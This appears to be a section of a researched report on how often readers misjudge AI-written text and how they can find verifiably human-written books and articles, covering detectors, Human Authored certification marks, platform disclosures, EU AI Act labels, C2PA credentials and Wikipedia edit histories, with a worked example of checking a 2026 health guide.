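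Some of these accusations are well founded, for example when several reviewers of the same book independently mention leftover chatbot responses or an author who doesn't exist. Other reviewers use "AI-generated" just to call a book shallow or formulaic. Reviewers who raised the suspicion also complained much more about thin content than other critics did, so a dull book may attract the accusation even if a person wrote all of it. Star ratings don't help shoppers much here, since the book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars.

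The best evidence that readers suspect the wrong people comes from a study of admissions officers by Isley and colleagues. Each officer read up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as human-written and half as AI-generated. About a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero. The published shares imply that the officers suspected roughly 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones. At those rates, if only one essay in ten had been AI-written, about four in five of the applicants they suspected would have written their own essays.

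The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and whether the detector had flagged the essay. In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of details about the applicant. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of that drop. The school had banned AI but ran no detector, so any penalty must have come from what readers noticed or thought they noticed.

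A 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests how suspicion could spread. People trusted human-written profiles less if they believed AI had helped to write them. This happened when readers thought that only some of the profiles were AI-written, which is now the normal situation in a bookshop, a newspaper or a search result. Dolezal and colleagues fear that readers could respond by discounting everything they read online, and that dishonest people could then dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

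The idea that AI writing will reduce readers' trust in published text is so far a prediction. Overall trust in news was 40% in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, the same as in the two previous years, although AI-written articles had become common over that period. Some readers could have lost trust without the average changing, and trust in news depends on much besides AI. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to show people the same human-written texts after different amounts of exposure to AI writing and see whether their trust declines.

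## How readers can find text that is verifiably human-written

Readers rarely recognise AI text, so those who want human writing do better to look for evidence of where a text came from. The strongest evidence is a date before ChatGPT's release. For newer text, readers have to rely on someone's claim that a person wrote it, and how much they can trust that claim depends on who makes it, what they checked and what they would lose by lying.

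### Text from before ChatGPT

A paper book that a library bought in 2019 can be treated as human-written, because language models had produced very little published text by then and nobody can alter the library's copy. The publisher states the year on the copyright page, and the library's catalogue often has an independent record of the date. Readers can check these by visiting the library, or they can buy a second-hand copy and check the copyright page.

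The date of the wording matters, and it can be much later than the date of the work. A textbook's copyright page may list a first edition from 2009 and a fourth from 2025, and a model could have written any paragraph added in the fourth. E-books are harder to check because a publisher can replace the file behind an old listing. Amazon requires publishers to declare AI-generated text when they edit and republish an existing book, but buyers don't see that declaration.

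Even when a book is old, its translation may be machine-written. A cheap English e-book of *Crime and Punishment* (1866), for example, may contain a translation that a model produced last month. Amazon's rules require publishers to credit the translator, and allow "Anonymous" only for older translations whose translator is unknown. If a listing gives no translator, a printed edition of an old translation, such as Constance Garnett's from 1914, is a safer choice.

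A webpage's date is weaker evidence, since whoever runs the site can type any date. A copy in the Internet Archive is better because the archive records when it saved the page. An article dated 2019 can be treated as human-written if a copy saved before December 2022 has the same wording. The wording has to match because the owner may have rewritten the page after the archive saved it. If the earliest copy is from 2024, the 2019 date could still be genuine, because the archive misses many pages.

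Authors and publishers registered more than ten million American ISBNs from 2023 to 2025, and a reader who trusts only older books gives up all of these recent titles, including the human-written ones. This matters little for Victorian novels but a great deal for tax law, software and medicine, where readers need current information. An early publication date also shows only that a person wrote the text, and that person may have been a ghostwriter.

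### Marks for human-written books

Writers' organisations in the United States, Britain and Canada run partner schemes called Human Authored, and a British company, Books By People, runs a separate scheme. Publishers Weekly (2026) and Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) report the American and British uptake. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the Canadian terms.

| Scheme | Who can use the mark | What it rests on | Uptake |
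|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, US (since January 2025) | Authors of books published in the US; free for members, $10 a title for others | Signed licence agreement and identity check | Over 3,000 authors, 5,000 titles (March 2026) |
| Society of Authors, UK (since March 2026) | Members, for titles from 2020 onwards | Signed declaration | Over 1,400 authors, 2,000 books (September 2026) |
| Writers' Union of Canada (since November 2026) | Members, for books they wrote alone, from 2020 onwards | Legal declaration | Almost 3,000 members can apply |
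| Books By People, UK | Publishers, for an annual fee | Review of each title's writing history | Five publishers (October 2026) |

The three Human Authored schemes rely on the author's word. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, acknowledged that the Guild doesn't vet manuscripts and said that no reliable detection method exists. Her second claim is too sweeping, given how well Pangram did in the Guild's own test. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* says the Guild may buy detection software if it finds a reliable product.

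The American rules about AI use are stricter than Amazon's. Authors can accept word-level corrections from a grammar checker, but can't have a model rewrite whole sentences beyond a trivial amount. The Guild also considers using AI to develop characters or plot to be against the spirit of the mark, even if none of the AI's wording survives. A novel that a chatbot rephrased throughout might therefore not have to be declared to Amazon, but it would not qualify for the Guild's mark. The Canadian rules are looser about planning and allow brainstorming and outlining with AI.

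Someone who lies to the Guild breaks a licence agreement and infringes a trademark, and may have to pay damages. The Guild compares this to a publishing contract, in which authors also promise that their work is original and publishers don't independently verify it. The comparison is fair, but a publisher has usually paid for the book and worked on it with the author, so it has more chances to notice a problem.

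The threat is also hard to carry out. The Guild advises publishers never to rely on detectors alone, so it would presumably need other proof before suing an author over the mark, such as a chatbot reply left in the book or an account from someone who had worked on it. An author who pasted in good AI-written prose and kept quiet about it would be very hard to catch.

Rasenberger argues that the paperwork is enough to deter scammers, who don't "put a lot of effort into things". This is plausible for people who mass-produce books, especially since the Guild normally allows ten certifications a year. The paperwork does much less to stop an author with one AI-written novel and a strong reason to pass it off as their own. In Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, the organiser of another author initiative admitted, "I cannot control if people lie", and relied on readers to report suspicious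 books.

Printing the Authors Guild's logo without permission is easier than lying on the form, but readers can catch this for free by checking the Guild's public database of registered titles, described in *Human Authored Certification*. The database is a better test than the cover because a book may legitimately carry the logo without its registration number. Translations need their own certificate, as do new editions with a lot of added or revised text.

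Most human authors have never applied for a mark, so a missing mark is not evidence that a book was written by AI. The 5,000 titles in the American scheme, some of them older books, equal less than 1% of the 640,000 ISBNs that traditional publishers registered in 2025 alone.

### A certifier that looks at drafts

Books By People asks for evidence of how an author wrote the book. Its reviewers consider the author's account of the writing, the manuscript's history and what the company calls signature analysis, according to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*. Readers can reach a public directory of certified titles through a QR code.

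In October 2025, the company was certifying whole publishers after reading sample titles and examining how they edited books, and the first stamped book was due a month later (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Its co-founder Esme Dennys said then that it had rejected automated detectors because they were too easy to fool and made mistakes. The company now reviews individual titles. The first books with its newly registered mark were due by the end of 2026, according to *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), the Taiwanese news agency 中央社's summary of a WIRED report.

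Britain's Intellectual Property Office published the certification mark in its *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026), and Books By People says the office examined and approved the rules for using it. The office does not check the books, and 中央社 points out that the company itself decides whether each title meets the standard.

This is the most demanding of the four schemes, and a publisher that invented a writing history would have to deceive a reviewer who had asked to see it. But drafts are weak evidence here, as in disputes, because authors who used AI can often produce them too. The company calls its review short and quick, and it earns its income from the publishers it certifies. Applying is free, but members pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish, according to Books By People's *Become a Certified Publisher*. Many auditors are paid this way, which gives them some reason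 not to be too strict.

According to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark, while Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. The contract may help the publisher, but readers don't see it.

### What Amazon and Substack show

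Amazon keeps authors' AI declarations in its internal records only, and they don't affect royalties or search ranking, according to ScribeCount, which makes software for self-published authors. An author therefore loses nothing by answering honestly. If Amazon displayed the answers, many more authors would have a reason to lie, so public labels might be less accurate than the private declarations.

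Claims that Amazon has tightened this rule seem to be wrong. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the current page with 94 archived copies going back to September 2023 and found the same wording throughout. Holloway's *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (2026) reported that Amazon did cut its upload limit to two books per format a week. The man with 445 ChatGPT-written books, who tried to add ten a week, would now have to slow down, but he could still publish 104 e-books a year, and nothing on their pages would identify them as AI-written. An Amazon spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company removes books that break its guidelines "whether AI-generated or not", and AI-generated text alone doesn't break them.

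Since July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack has shown readers estimates from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. The estimates don't depend on the writer's honesty, which makes them more useful than a declaration that nobody sees, and readers can see them for free. But Substack doesn't vouch for how anyone wrote their text, so readers who rely on the estimates are relying on Pangram.

A "human" result from Pangram is more or less reassuring depending on which models writers use. If 30% of the newsletters on some subject are AI-written (an invented figure) and Pangram misses 5% of those, a newsletter that passes has about a 2% chance of being AI-written. If all the AI writers switch to a model whose text Pangram misses 80% of the time, as it did with Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, the chance is about 26%, close to the original 30%. A writer can also run a draft through Pangram before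 publishing and keep rewriting until its estimate of AI use falls.

### The European label for text on public matters

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI models to watermark or otherwise mark their output, but readers are more likely to notice the disclosures required by Article 50(4). Since 2 August 2026, anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, has had to disclose this. Readers rely on the publisher to label the text accurately, and national authorities can fine publishers who leave the label out.

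The labelling duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A town council must label a chatbot's notice about drinking water if nobody reads it before it's posted, but a newspaper can publish the same notice without a label if an editor checks it and the paper takes responsibility for it. The rule also doesn't cover private individuals writing for non-professional purposes, or most novels, which aren't meant to inform the public on matters of public interest.

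The exemption makes sense if the aim is to have somebody answer for mistakes, but it removes most of the label's value for readers who want to know who wrote the text. A label is good evidence of AI text, since few publishers would falsely label human writing as AI-written. But an unlabelled article could be entirely human-written, or a model could have written every sentence before an editor approved it. The Article doesn't define how thorough a review must be, and readers can't see how long an editor spent on the text.

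### Signed files and edit histories

A provenance record is evidence of how a text was made. The best-known standard for attaching one to a file comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA credential works roughly as follows:

1. A program that creates or edits a file writes a short record of what it did, for example which software made the file and whether AI generated any of it.
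2. The program computes a hash of the file, a string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one letter changed.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key. A certificate ties that key to the signer, often the software's maker.
4. The reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both match, nobody has altered the file or the record since the signing.

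A valid signature is very hard to forge, but someone can get a genuine credential for AI-written text by retyping a chatbot's chapter in a word processor. The credential shows that a person typed the text in that program, but readers cannot tell from it who composed the words. A word processor records only what somebody typed or pasted, so its credential covers only the file and the software. Credentials are much more informative for photographs, because the camera records the scene itself.

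Credentials are also easy to lose, because they normally disappear when somebody copies the text into a new document or prints it. A watermark in the word choices survives copying. A credential that records AI use is therefore strong evidence, but a missing one doesn't show whether AI was used. Readers can check credentials for free, but the standard has spread mainly through images and video, and few books carry one. Its most practical use in publishing may be to let readers confirm that an e-book is the publisher's unaltered file.

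Amlet, a company in Milan, runs a registry where publishers can register and timestamp works using a digital text fingerprint that became an international standard in May 2024, according to Publishers Weekly. An entry can show that a text existed by a certain day, but one made after ChatGPT's release can't show that the text is older than ChatGPT. A seller can also register a novel written by a chatbot as easily as one written by a person.

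Edit histories give more detail because they show how a text developed over days or months, but most writers don't publish them. Wikipedia is an exception, since anyone can open an article's "View history" page and see every past version with its date.

### Wikipedia, publishers and named authors

English-language Wikipedia editors agreed in March 2026 to prohibit the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. They may still use models for basic copy-editing of their own writing and for translating articles from other languages, if a person checks the result. Administrators can delete a page without the usual discussion if a model evidently wrote it and nobody reviewed it.

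However, volunteers enforce the rule after text is posted, and most contributors use pseudonyms, so some AI text will get through. A reader can get a firmer guarantee from the article's history by opening the last version from before 30 November 2022 and comparing it with the current one. The old version contains no chatbot prose, although simple programs did write some early articles, such as those one contributor generated about American towns from census data in 2002. For any paragraph added later, the reader has to rely on the rule and on whoever has checked the text.

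Book publishers offer readers accountability more than proof that a book is human-written. They have reputations to protect, and some will withdraw a book when the evidence against it mounts, as the cancellations of 2026 showed. A reader who finds a publisher's AI policy should check whether it forbids AI-generated text or only promises "responsible" use. The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* only invited publishers, agents and prize bodies to pledge ethical use of generative AI, so readers could not have inferred from a signature that a publisher's books were human-written. The society withdrew from the charter on 21 October 2026 after members objected (Davis, 2026, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*).

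Readers often can't check a newspaper's AI policy, because few of the American newspapers that researchers examined in 2025 had made one public.

A named author is useful if the name leads to a person with a record that the text's publisher didn't create, such as earlier books or a university post. A byline doesn't help if readers can find no such record, as with "Margaux Blanchard". Even a real name can be misused. In 2023 the publishing reporter Jane Friedman found books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and believed were AI-generated.

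### Checking a health guide from 2026

Suppose a reader finds a paperback on Amazon about lowering blood pressure through diet. It appeared there in May 2026, credits a doctor as its author and averages 4.7 stars. In some health niches, a detector has flagged most well-rated new books as AI-written, so the reader might reasonably start by assuming a 70% chance that AI wrote this one.

1. **Look for an older edition.** The copyright page gives 2026 as the first edition, so the date is no help. If the book had first come out in 2014, a library copy would be a human-written alternative, though an outdated one.
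2. **Trace the author.** Medical regulators in many countries have a free online register of doctors. The reader searches it for the name, then checks whether the doctor's own website or hospital page mentions the book, in case somebody borrowed the name. This takes perhaps ten minutes. If nothing turns up, it is best to choose another book.
3. **Search for a certificate.** If the Authors Guild's database lists the title, someone whose identity the Guild has verified has signed a promise that a person wrote it. The reader can't conclude anything if it isn't there. Amazon's page won't help, because the declaration is hidden.
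4. **Scan the free preview.** Suppose the detector misses 5% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text. A flag raises the 70% to over 99%, and a pass lowers it to about 10%, though only for the pages in the preview. A publisher would need more than this to cancel a contract, but a reader who simply doesn't buy the book needs far less proof. Accusing the author in a review is another matter.
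5. **Check the advice itself.** The reader picks a few claims that could do harm and compares them with a national health service or a medical society. Salt substitutes are a good test for this book. Many contain potassium, which can be dangerous for people with kidney disease or on certain blood-pressure drugs, and a guide that recommends them without a warning is unsafe whoever wrote it. The reader should also look up two or three of the cited studies to see whether they exist and support the claims.

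If time is short, the last step should come first, because human authorship doesn't establish accuracy. An American guide that a careful doctor wrote in 2015 would define high blood pressure as 140/90 or above. American heart specialists lowered that threshold to 130/80 in 2017, so the book would pass every test of human authorship but give readers an outdated threshold.
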